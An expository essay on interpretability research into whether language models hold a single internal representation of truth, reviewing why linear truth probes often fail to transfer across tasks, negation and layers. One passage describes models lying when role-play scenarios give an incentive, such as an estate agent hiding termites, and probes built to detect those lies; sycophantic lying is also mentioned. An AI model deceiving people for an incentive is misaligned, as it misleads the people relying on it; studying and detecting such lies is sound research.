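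Correctness is also an awkward label, because a probe can often predict it from cues other than the truth of the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe at the end of the question, before the Mistral model had written anything, reached 0.76 on trivia. It may have detected which questions the model tends to get right. On WinoBias, a dataset about pronouns and occupations, such a probe reached 0.82. Models often make mistakes there when the right answer contradicts a gender stereotype, so the probe might have detected whether a sentence fits the stereotype, which would not help with arithmetic. If each dataset has its own cues, correctness probes could fail to transfer even in a model with a single representation of truth.

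The probes do seem to read more than the difficulty of the question. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to select one. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The gains were large where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. Difficulty cannot explain this, since it is the same for all 30 answers. But each probe was used only on the task it was trained on, so the experiment does not show that probes for different tasks read the same thing.

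In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to predict whether answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were correct on seven datasets. The probes worked on the tasks they were trained on and transferred among three datasets of general factual questions, but they mostly failed to transfer between these and biology or mathematics.

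To explain the pattern, they compared the directions of the probes using cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs of probes were what they call near-orthogonal, by which they mean a cosine below 0.5. That is a generous definition. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and activations in the Qwen model have 3,584 numbers. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, above or below zero. By that standard, a cosine of 0.4 would be a considerable overlap, although probes fitted to the same model might also line up for reasons unrelated to truth.

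Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. Differences in cosine similarity account for only about 35% of the variation in how much performance was lost, although Azizian and colleagues describe the geometry as the cause of the failures.

They also trained sparse probes, which a penalty forces to use only a few of the 3,584 numbers. For most pairs of tasks, the numbers the probes used overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when several numbers carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two sparse probes could therefore use different numbers to detect the same thing.

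Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found nearly orthogonal directions that still transfer between tasks. They gave five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a question followed by a candidate answer, so they were probing the truth of the input, not the correctness of the model's own answer. For each task, they averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over up to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to pick answers. No two directions from different tasks had a cosine similarity above 0.31. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for ARC (school science questions) and MMLU biology (exam questions) had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on the biology questions by 20 percentage points over the model's own output probabilities, while the biology direction did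 not improve accuracy on those same questions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the biology direction was a poor estimate because the available training sets were small and noisy. If so, the low cosine similarity may partly reflect noise and be weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

The clearest failure was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In three of the models, the ARC direction improved accuracy there by 5 to 13 points, while a direction fitted to TruthfulQA improved it by 38 to 45 points, so the ARC direction missed most of the information that was available. The ARC direction also made the models worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts. But directions fitted to HellaSwag helped only one of the three models, so in the other two there was little for any direction to transfer.

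Azizian and colleagues found that even probes trained on six tasks did clearly worse on a seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. Probes restricted to weighted combinations of the six tasks' separate directions also fell short, as did a non-linear probe with 16 sub-networks. However, a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks came close to matching the seven specialised probes, and so did the plain sum of the specialised probes' weights.

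The failures matter when a probe is used to detect errors. Probes trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh classified 34% of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A much stricter cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then classified only 24% of correct answers as correct.

Ying and colleagues found that linear probes transfer well between most of the domains they tested, but not to sycophantic lying.

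### Harder versions of one task

Comparing trivia with mathematics changes the subject, question style and required skill all at once. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement. They probed four Llama and Gemma models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, for whether the input was true.

One of their tasks uses statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy: Rome, Milan." A model can check this by looking at each city separately, but with five cities it has to keep a count. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The two-city probe's improvement over guessing was therefore only about a fifth of the five-city probe's (0.07 versus 0.32).

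Both tasks rely on the same knowledge of where cities are, so a lack of geographical knowledge does not explain the failure. Probes' performance on the task they were trained on dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from counting than from the length of the list. However, Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, and that their probes may have found task-specific features that merely correlate with truth.

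Probes trained on arithmetic equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. This low transfer is unsurprising because the activations contained only a faint signal of truth for equations with several operations. Activations for true and false equations overlapped heavily, and with one form of prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on them.

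The model may not have computed the answer by the end of the statement, in which case there would be no judgement for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so it is unclear whether the models could count the cities or solve the equations. The five-city result remains the better evidence of failed transfer, because a probe made for that task did find a fairly strong signal.

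The table compares the main failures.

| Study | What the probe read | Models | Result | Was it decodable in the failing domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann, negation | Truth of the input | LLaMA 30b | Accuracy fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.37–0.41 | Not tested; yes in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Levinstein and Herrmann, contrast-consistent search | Truth of the input | LLaMA 30b | Accuracy of 0.50–0.57 | Yes for affirmative sentences; not tested for negated ones |
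| Haller and colleagues | Truth of the input | Ten models, 1B–70B | AUROC fell as wording became more unusual | Less and less, even with new probes |
| Orgad and colleagues | Correctness of the model's answer | Two Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 8B models | Transferred probes rarely beat output scores | Yes, AUROC of 0.75–0.97 in one Mistral model |
| Azizian and colleagues | Correctness of the model's answer | Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B | Little transfer between factual questions, biology and mathematics | Yes |
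| Armstrong and colleagues, ARC to TruthfulQA | Truth of a supplied answer | Three models, 1B–2B | Gain of 5–13 points, against 38–45 for TruthfulQA's own direction | Yes |
| Poulis and colleagues, two cities to five | Truth of the input | Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC of 0.57 | Yes, AUROC of 0.82 |

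## What do critics infer from the failures, and does it follow?

The argument from these failures to the absence of a single belief representation has three premises.

1. If a model had a single belief representation, a probe trained in one domain would find it.
2. A probe that had found it would also work in other domains.
3. Probes trained in one domain often fail in others.

If all three premises are true, the model has no single belief representation. Plenty of evidence shows that probes fail in new domains. A probe that had found the representation would also transfer, almost by definition, because a single representation is one that the same decoding scheme can read in every domain. The exceptions are domains where the model has no correct judgement for the probe to read, or has not formed one by the layer being probed. The weak premise is that a probe trained in one domain would find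 the representation.

Part of the trouble is that the phrase "a probe" is ambiguous. If it means any probe, a single failure is enough to reach the conclusion, but the premise is very implausible, because every training set, however narrow, would have to lead to the right variable. If it means some probe, the premise is more plausible, but critics would have to show that every probe fails, not just a few.

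### How a probe can miss a variable that is there

One version of the invented model has only two numbers, t and f. In every domain, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other number, f, is now +2 if a statement sounds familiar and −2 if it doesn't. The later layers use t whenever the output depends on whether a statement is true, so this model has a single belief representation by construction.

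Now suppose we train a probe in a domain where all the true statements sound familiar and none of the false ones do. The activation (t, f) is (1, 2) for true statements and (−1, −2) for false ones. Difference of means and logistic regression both give the direction (1, 2), so the probe's score is t + 2f. Its performance therefore depends on how familiarity relates to truth in the test domain.

| Test domain | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | AUROC |
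|---|---|---|---|
| True statements sound familiar | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Familiarity is unrelated to truth | 5 or −3 | 3 or −5 | 0.75 |
| False statements sound familiar | −3 | 3 | 0 |

The direction (1, 0) would have an AUROC of 1 in all three domains. The probe did not learn this direction because nothing in the training domain separated truth from familiarity.

A probe can use f even when t alone gives perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They considered activations that divide into numbers that depend on the concept of interest and numbers that don't, where the concept's numbers separate the two classes perfectly. Their probe chooses the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest training examples. Logistic regression ends up at the same boundary on such data if it trains for long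 enough. If the other numbers happen to predict the label for just the examples nearest the boundary, giving those numbers some weight widens the gap, so the probe uses them even though its accuracy was already 100%. In the invented model, the gap on each side is 1 along the direction (1, 0) and √5, or about 2.24, along (1, 2).

The proof shows that the unwanted weight is not zero, but not that it is large enough to ruin transfer. In experiments, Kumar and colleagues also used a probe to delete a concept from a text classifier's activations. The more closely the concept correlated with the classifier's task, the more information about that task the deletion destroyed, so the effect can be large in practice. They did not study truth, but the result applies to probes in general, and in narrow sets of true and false statements, truth correlates with many other features.

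### Five explanations for one failure

A failure of transfer has at least five possible explanations, and only one of them requires that the model has no shared variable.

| Explanation | A new probe trained in the failing domain | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| The domains share no variable | Succeeds | No single scheme reads both domains at any layer |
| The old probe learned a property that merely correlates with truth | Succeeds if the model represents truth there | The old probe's errors follow that property, and its ranking reverses where the correlation does |
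| The old probe mixed a shared variable with local ones | Succeeds | Some transfer, and more of it if the training data break the link between the local variables and truth |
| The model has not yet computed truth at that layer | Fails, or reads something superficial | Transfer improves at later layers |
| The model doesn't know the answers, or has them wrong | Fails, or learns to reverse the model's judgements | The model's own answers are wrong too |

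All five explanations predict the failure, so we can't use the failure alone to decide which is right. Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues trained new probes in the domains where the old ones failed, and the new probes worked well. This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have either separate variables or a shared variable that the old probe missed or diluted.

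Poulis and colleagues found a case in which a probe's ability to generalize depended on the layer. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones, at each of the model's 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements. Between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe transferred well. Someone who had looked only at layer 7 might have concluded that the model had no common variable for plain and negated statements.

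The layer also matters when comparing subjects, because probes can detect the truth of simple facts at earlier layers than the truth of arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly. Arithmetic and geography can therefore share a usable direction, at least when the arithmetic is easy.

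Probing a layer too early, before the model has worked out whether a sentence is true, cannot explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers, where their model should have finished this computation for simple sentences, although it may have been discarding the result to prepare the next word. Azizian and colleagues probed both the last layer and one three-quarters of the way through the model, and found similar results.

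### What the critics conclude

Levinstein and Herrmann, whose negation results started much of this debate, do not make the argument above. They conclude that the original probes were probably not finding representations of truth, and that this should make us wary of the method. They call the question of whether language models have beliefs "largely an empirical matter".

Herrmann and Levinstein defend the possibility that language models have beliefs against writers who think a system trained to predict the next word cannot have them. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit will still form beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help in making a profit. A model might likewise keep track of truth because it helps with prediction. In their later paper, they write that earlier probing techniques failed because they "didn't look for the right thing", while remaining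 open to the possibility that models have no belief-like representation.

Orgad and colleagues go much further, writing that their results indicate that "LLMs encode multiple, distinct notions of truth". They argue partly by analogy that because models solve different kinds of problem with different internal mechanisms, they probably encode truthfulness with different mechanisms too. But a model could use one mechanism to add numbers and another to recall where Paris is, and still store whether each statement is true in a single variable that later layers read.

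The phrase "notions of truth" implies more than separate encodings. If a model had one state for the truth of arithmetic and another for the truth of geography, both could encode the same notion, just as two library catalogues can record the same thing about different books. Showing that the notions differ would require evidence that the model treats "true" differently in the two cases, which failed transfer does not provide.

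Orgad and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere. They could not explain why probes transferred better from trivia to mathematics than from mathematics to trivia. They say that such patterns suggest hidden links between unrelated tasks, and that more diverse training data might improve transfer. Both remarks are at least as consistent with a shared variable that narrow training obscures as with separate encodings.

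Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models "likely have multiple geometries of truth", and call these "irreconcilable". They attribute poor transfer to an intrinsic limitation rather than to how researchers train probes, partly because their more complex probe did no better on a new task than a linear one. But they trained both probes on the same six tasks. If those tasks contain misleading correlations, a more flexible probe can learn them just as easily, so the comparison tests only the probe's architecture and doesn't rule out the training data as a cause.

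Their main geometric evidence is that probes for different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions. The invented model, with one more number added, shows why this is weak evidence against a shared variable. Let g be another local cue, which matches truth in a second domain as f does in the first, and let each cue be zero outside its own domain. The two domains' probes then have directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) for the numbers (t, f, g). Their cosine similarity is

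(1·1 + 2·0 + 0·2) / (√5 · √5) = 0.2,

although both probes use t. If the local cues are k times as strong as t, the cosine is 1 / (1 + k²), which falls to 0.1 when k is 3. A local cue only slightly stronger than the shared one would therefore bring it below 0.5, the cut-off that Azizian and colleagues use.

They also plotted the activations with a method that places similar ones close together. Most tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differed little by comparison. They suggest that this clustering is why probes fail to transfer. However, activations for biology and arithmetic will differ because the vocabulary and subject matter differ, however the model represents truth. If each activation were the sum of a large vector for the task and a small shared vector for truth, the plot would show the same clusters even though the truth direction was identical in all of them.

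*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes correctness directions for different tasks as lying in "near-independent subspaces". It compares the same three tasks as Armstrong and colleagues and reports the same maximum cosine similarity, so it adds little independent support. Ying and colleagues infer from failures like these that general and specific directions coexist.

### Marks and Tegmark's three hypotheses

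Marks and Tegmark had considered the absence of a shared variable before most of these studies appeared. In the October 2023 version of their paper, they reported that truth directions in LLaMA-13B often agreed between sets of statements but sometimes did not. The directions for plain and negated statements about cities were roughly at right angles, while those for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in nearly opposite ways. They listed three hypotheses:

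- The model has no truth direction, only directions for other features that sometimes correlate with truth, such as the association between a city and its country.
- The model represents the truth of different types of statement separately, "without having a unified truth feature".
- The model has a truth direction, along with other features whose correlation with truth varies from one set of statements to another.

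*The Geometry of Truth* favours the explanation that models have a truth direction but also represent other features that correlate with truth in only some datasets. Without a truth direction, it argues, one of these other features would have to match truth in all the paper's datasets and also control how the model handles true and false statements. The paper also found that directions fitted to statements about cities together with their negations influenced the model's answers more than directions fitted to the unnegated statements alone.

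These reasons are mainly evidence against the hypothesis that there are only correlates. They are weaker evidence against the more important hypothesis here, that separate types of statement have separate truth features. A later version of the paper has more direct evidence. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from "larger than" statements and added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish–English translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false translations as true with the same confidence as it does true ones, the effect was 0.71. If comparisons and translations had wholly separate truth features, adding the direction from comparisons should not have changed the model's verdicts about translations.

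But a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, had an effect of 0.70. The paper notes that likelihood and truth correlate very strongly in the translations, so the comparison direction may have worked partly by making a translation seem likely. Fitting a direction to statements and their opposites had mixed results. Adding negated statements to the city data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, while adding "smaller than" to "larger than" lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. Separate truth features therefore remain possible, though the transfer of influence between such different statements makes complete separation less likely.

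### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also offer conceptual reasons to doubt probes, which would apply even if transfer had been better. One reason is that other properties coincide with truth on any statements researchers can label. They list "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others. A probe for any of these would score very well. It might even beat a probe for truth if the labels contain mistakes, because the probe learns to predict the labels. For example, the training data labels as "true" the statement that humans have exactly five senses, which matches what textbooks say better than it matches biology.

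Testing can eliminate some of the candidates, such as "true and contains no negation". A probe for this property would classify every negated sentence as false, so its accuracy on a balanced set of negated sentences would be about 0.5. The probes did worse than that on negated scientific facts, so they must have been detecting something else as well. Researchers can also use statements about popular myths to distinguish truth from common belief. But they cannot distinguish truth from what the best-informed people believe, because the labels come from those people's beliefs.

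This argument is about how we find the representation, since the labels would be just as ambiguous if the model had a perfect internal variable for truth. It also raises the question of whether a state that matches both truth and expert opinion represents one rather than the other. That question about the state's meaning arises in the same way whether the model has one such state or several.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest an experiment that would help with labelling. A prompt says that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, and that someone draws a ball at random. The statement "The ball drawn is purple" gets the label 0.4. Researchers could produce any number of such statements, and there is no common belief about an urn invented for the prompt. But the label would still match what the prompt implies, so a probe could be tracking that.

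### Why coherence cannot single out truth

Methods that train without labels avoid this problem by looking for readings that obey the laws of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that other properties obey them too. Let x be a sentence and P(x) the claim that x has some property, such as being commonly believed. For any probability function Pr,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1.

The second expression is the negation of the first, and the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose "Bats can see" has a probability of 0.95 of being true, but only 0.3 of being both true and commonly believed. The probability that it is false or not commonly believed is then 0.7. A probe that output 0.3 for the sentence and 0.7 for its negation would be consistent even though it would not be measuring truth.

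The example is weaker than it looks because the probe checks the two sentences for different properties. For "Bats can see", it checks whether the sentence is true and commonly believed. For "Bats cannot see", it checks whether the sentence is true or "Bats can see" is not commonly believed. If it checked whether both sentences were true and commonly believed, the second would get at most 0.05. The outputs would then add up to no more than 0.35, and a consistency test would reject the probe. To pass, the probe has to detect which sentence contains the negation, as two of the three probes in the contrast-consistent search experiment had learned to do.

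The conclusion still holds, because other properties pass without this trick. For example, if everyone has an opinion about bats, "most people believe it" is true of exactly one of the two sentences. A test with conjunctions could rule that property out. If one person believes A and B, another only A, and a third only B, most of them believe each claim but only one believes both. No such test would rule out "believed by person X" if X's beliefs are consistent.

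None of this is evidence against the representation existing, since the identity holds for every probability function, whatever is inside the model. It shows only that a search for coherence may find the wrong variable. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with random words, for example, a plot of the activations still separated positive film reviews from negative ones, though less prominently than it separated them by the random word. The information about sentiment was therefore present, but the probes had found a more conspicuous feature.

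### The unreliable uncle

Even a probe with accurate outputs may not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a nephew who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, so it will use the model's activations in whatever way achieves that. This is one reason for the use criterion.

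The story gives us a reason not to treat a probe's output as a belief, but no reason to doubt that a belief representation exists. The uncle has definite beliefs, and his nephew mistakes each one for its opposite.

Transfer can also fail because a probe is trained on the facts instead of on the model's beliefs. Suppose the uncle in the story is always right about the weather. If the nephew learned from share prices to reverse everything the uncle says, his weather forecasts will all be wrong. The uncle forms and uses his beliefs in the same way on both subjects, and the reversal comes entirely from the nephew's training. Similarly, if a model believed a set of popular myths, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would have an AUROC near 0 on them. Researchers should therefore check what the model itself answers before treating a reversed ranking as a sign of separate encodings.

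### A logical argument against truth probes

Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction* (2026), argues that no probe can capture truth, because language can describe the probe. The argument uses a version of the liar paradox: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe scores it as false, and false if the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives the ordinary liar sentence a stable value of 0.5, but a sentence stating that its own score is below 0.5 brings the paradox back. This rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but not a belief representation, which can be wrong or undecided about some sentences, as people are about the liar paradox. The argument also applies equally to a single direction, a nonlinear probe and a collection of probes for separate domains, so it gives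 no reason to prefer several encodings to one. Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful, and built a small one for Qwen3.5-4B that classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to the paradoxical ones.

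## Can the failure on negated sentences be traced to a mixture of two directions?

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced this kind of failure to two directions in a model's activations. A general truth direction points from false to true for every sentence. A polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. Because both directions point from false to true for affirmative sentences, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two and can fail on negated ones.

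### How the mixture misleads a probe

Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version of this account, the activation is

h = t(a·u + b·p·v),

where u is the general direction, v is the polarity-sensitive one, and a and b are their strengths. Both vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other.

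If a = 1 and b = 2, true affirmative sentences have the activation u + 2v and false ones have −u − 2v, so a probe trained on them points along u + 2v. The table lists the amounts of u and v in each activation and compares this probe's scores with those of a probe along u.

| Sentence | Activation | Score along u + 2v | Score along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
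| True, negated | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences fixes this. The amounts of v then cancel in the averages, which are (1, 0) for true sentences and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference of means points along u.

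If a = 2 and b = 1 instead, the affirmative-only probe points along 2u + v. A true negated sentence has the activation (2, −1) and scores 4 − 1 = 3, so the probe transfers to negated sentences. In general, the probe gives a negated sentence the score t(a² − b²). It transfers if the general component is stronger and reverses if the polarity-sensitive component is stronger. The direction u exists in both cases, so transfer here tests which component is stronger, not whether the model has a general one.

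The same algebra helps explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's retrained probes improved so little. If a share s of both the true and the false training sentences is negated, the difference of means points along a·u + (1 − 2s)b·v. In their second test, s was about 0.03, which shrinks the unwanted v term by only 6%. With a = 1 and b = 2, the score of a true negated sentence would rise from −3 to −2.76, and s would have to exceed 0.375 for the probe to rank negated sentences correctly. These numbers are only a rough guide, because their probes were small neural networks, which can fit a minority of exceptions better than a difference of means.

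The polarity-sensitive direction tracks the product t·p, which is the truth value a sentence would have without its "not". "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but its t·p is −1 because "Paris is in Japan" is false. A model could learn this quantity, or something close to it, just from which words tend to occur together. The likelihood of a text behaves similarly. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that likelihood correlated with truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

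### Evidence for a general direction

Bürger and colleagues used statements on six topics: cities, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, classes of animals, inventors and scientific facts. They negated each statement by inserting "not", which gave them twelve datasets. Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and they read the activation over the final full stop at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They then approximated each activation as

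h ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·q,

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, g is the general direction and q is the polarity-sensitive one. Least squares gives the g and q that make the total squared error smallest. Unlike u and v, these two vectors can have any length and any angle between them.

They fitted both directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was near zero, as the account predicts. They found the same structure in LLaMA2-13B-chat, Gemma-7B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

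For this test, they subtracted each dataset's own average. This requires no truth labels, but it does require knowing which statements come from the same dataset. A lie detector has to judge one statement at a time, so they also built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which combines measurements along the general truth direction and a polarity direction. The polarity measurement lets the cut-off between true and false depend on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The first version of the method also multiplies the truth measurement by the square root of the number of tokens, because the measurement shrinks in longer statements.

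The table gives accuracies for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from that version of the paper, after training on affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topic, affirmative and negated | 94% | 94% | 82% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

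Ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, so overcoming the problem with negation required training data with enough negated sentences rather than a special probe.

TTPD helped more with unfamiliar material, though its 75% accuracy on joined statements is well below 94%. Part of the loss may come from a misplaced cut-off, since different types of statement need different cut-offs. The role-play test used scenarios such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. The model wrote its own replies, and Bürger sorted them by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clear honest answers and a remainder. Later conference slides by Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy on this test. The model usually lied when it had an incentive to and was usually honest otherwise, so a probe could score well by detecting the incentive. TTPD correctly classified about 90% of the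 honest replies from scenarios with an incentive, but there were only six such replies, too few to rule this out.

### Two separate features could look the same

A single direction can classify both affirmative and negated sentences even if the model has no truth feature common to both. Suppose a model had one truth feature, x, for affirmative sentences and an unrelated one, y, for negated sentences, where x and y are perpendicular vectors of length 1. An affirmative sentence with truth value t would have the activation t·x, and a negated one would have t·y. A probe along x + y would score both as t, so it would classify both kinds of sentence perfectly.

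This description is equivalent to the two-direction model with a = b. If u = (x + y)/√2, v = (x − y)/√2 and a = b = 1/√2, then a·u + b·v = x and a·u − b·v = y. When the two components are equally strong, we can't determine which description is right from affirmative and negated sentences alone.

Bürger and colleagues recognise that an affirmative and a negated truth direction would span the same plane as their general and polarity-sensitive directions. They prefer their own description because of number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two". True and false comparisons separated along the general direction but not along the polarity-sensitive one, as if the model treated them as neither affirmative nor negated. TTPD classified 97% to 98% of them correctly without any comparisons in its training data. Two separate features could explain this if number comparisons happened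 to activate both about equally. That is possible, but a shared direction explains the result without this extra assumption. Success on a third type of sentence is therefore stronger evidence for a shared feature than success on negated sentences.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies in the plane. They took the average activations of the true and the false statements in each dataset, centred them, and found the directions along which these averages varied most. The first two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance and roughly matched g and q, with cosine similarities of 0.87 and 0.93. If each of the twelve datasets had its own truth direction, all equally strong and at right angles to each other, any two directions would capture at most 2/12, or 17%, of the variance.

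The remainder, up to 40%, also contains some information about truth. After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones, which suggests that the model has topic-specific features that correlate with truth. A probe trained partly on statements joined by "and" also still transferred to other joined statements, so some shared structure remained. The researchers consider it minor because no third direction stood out. These results fit a shared variable mixed with local ones better than a single direction that carries everything related to truth.

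### The mixture changes from layer to layer

The angle between the affirmative and negated truth directions depends on the strengths of the two components. In the simplified model, its cosine is

(a² − b²) / (a² + b²),

which is close to −1 when the polarity-sensitive component dominates, 0 when the two are equal, and close to 1 when the general component dominates. Marks and Tegmark had seen this whole sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. Plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles somewhat later, and in the same direction in later layers still.

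Poulis and colleagues measured both components in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share was falling. If these polarity-sensitive and general shares are proportional to b² and a², respectively, the cosine is about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive by layer 16. This matches the reversed transfer in the model's early layers and the successful transfer in its middle ones.

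They conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects "a stage of transition in the model's processing" and is not a universal property of truth directions. Their description of the early probes as mainly capturing polarity is not quite right, because a probe for polarity alone would give true and false affirmative sentences the same score, and these probes separated them almost perfectly. The probes seem to have tracked whether a sentence would be true with any "not" removed.

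The layer results limit what Bürger and colleagues can claim about two dimensions, but they strengthen the case for a general direction. A shared feature is hardest to tell from two separate ones at layer 12, where the two components are about equally strong in Llama-3.1-8B. In later layers the affirmative and negated directions converge, which we would expect if the model were working out a single truth value but would have no reason to expect if the features were separate. Reading a later layer is also compatible with uniformity, provided the scheme specifies the layer in advance.

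The sequence also makes sense as a computation. The truth value of a sentence is the product of its polarity and the truth value it would have without "not". A linear probe cannot multiply two numbers, so it can read the truth value of both affirmative and negated sentences only after the model has computed this product. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a similar process for deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In this process, the model computes whether the two sentences describe the same event, represents their relative polarity, and then uses both signals to answer.

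A model may compute the right result without using it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that process negation correctly, even though the models often answer negated questions wrongly. Attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts, and disabling the parts responsible greatly improved the answers. A wrong answer to a negated question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a correct internal reading. But if the general truth direction carries that reading and a shortcut overrides it, the direction does less well on the use criterion for belief.

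The mixture is still the best explanation of the original failure, but researchers have demonstrated it only in other models, not in LLaMA 30b, the model Levinstein and Herrmann tested. Their probes failed in late layers, where results from newer models suggest they should have transferred. The general component may never have become dominant in the older model, or it may have weakened again by those layers.

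### Is the model or the probe at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the inconsistency is in the model itself. They trained four kinds of probe on the affirmative statements in Bürger and colleagues' collection and tested them on the negated ones, in eight models from the Llama family. Each model came in a base version and a version trained further for chat or instructions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

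| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. From this they infer that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, and that simple probes are good enough to find them. They also checked that the probes weren't creating the signal. The probes' AUROC on statements about animals was 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights.

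Capability seems to matter. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that probes transfer better in larger models, and that the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but shared in LLaMA-2-70B. Size cannot be the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger Llama-2-13B in the test by Bao and colleagues. It is hard to identify the cause from eight related models that differ in size, generation and training.

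Their test is also a poor measure of whether a model has a consistent truth direction. In the simplified model, an affirmative-only probe has an AUROC above 0.5 on negated sentences whenever a is greater than b. A language model with a = 1 and b = 2 would therefore fail on all six topics despite having a perfect general direction. Llama-2-13B-chat passed on only four topics, yet Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in it by training on both affirmative and negated sentences. The test can also be too lenient, because an AUROC of 0.51 counts as a pass.

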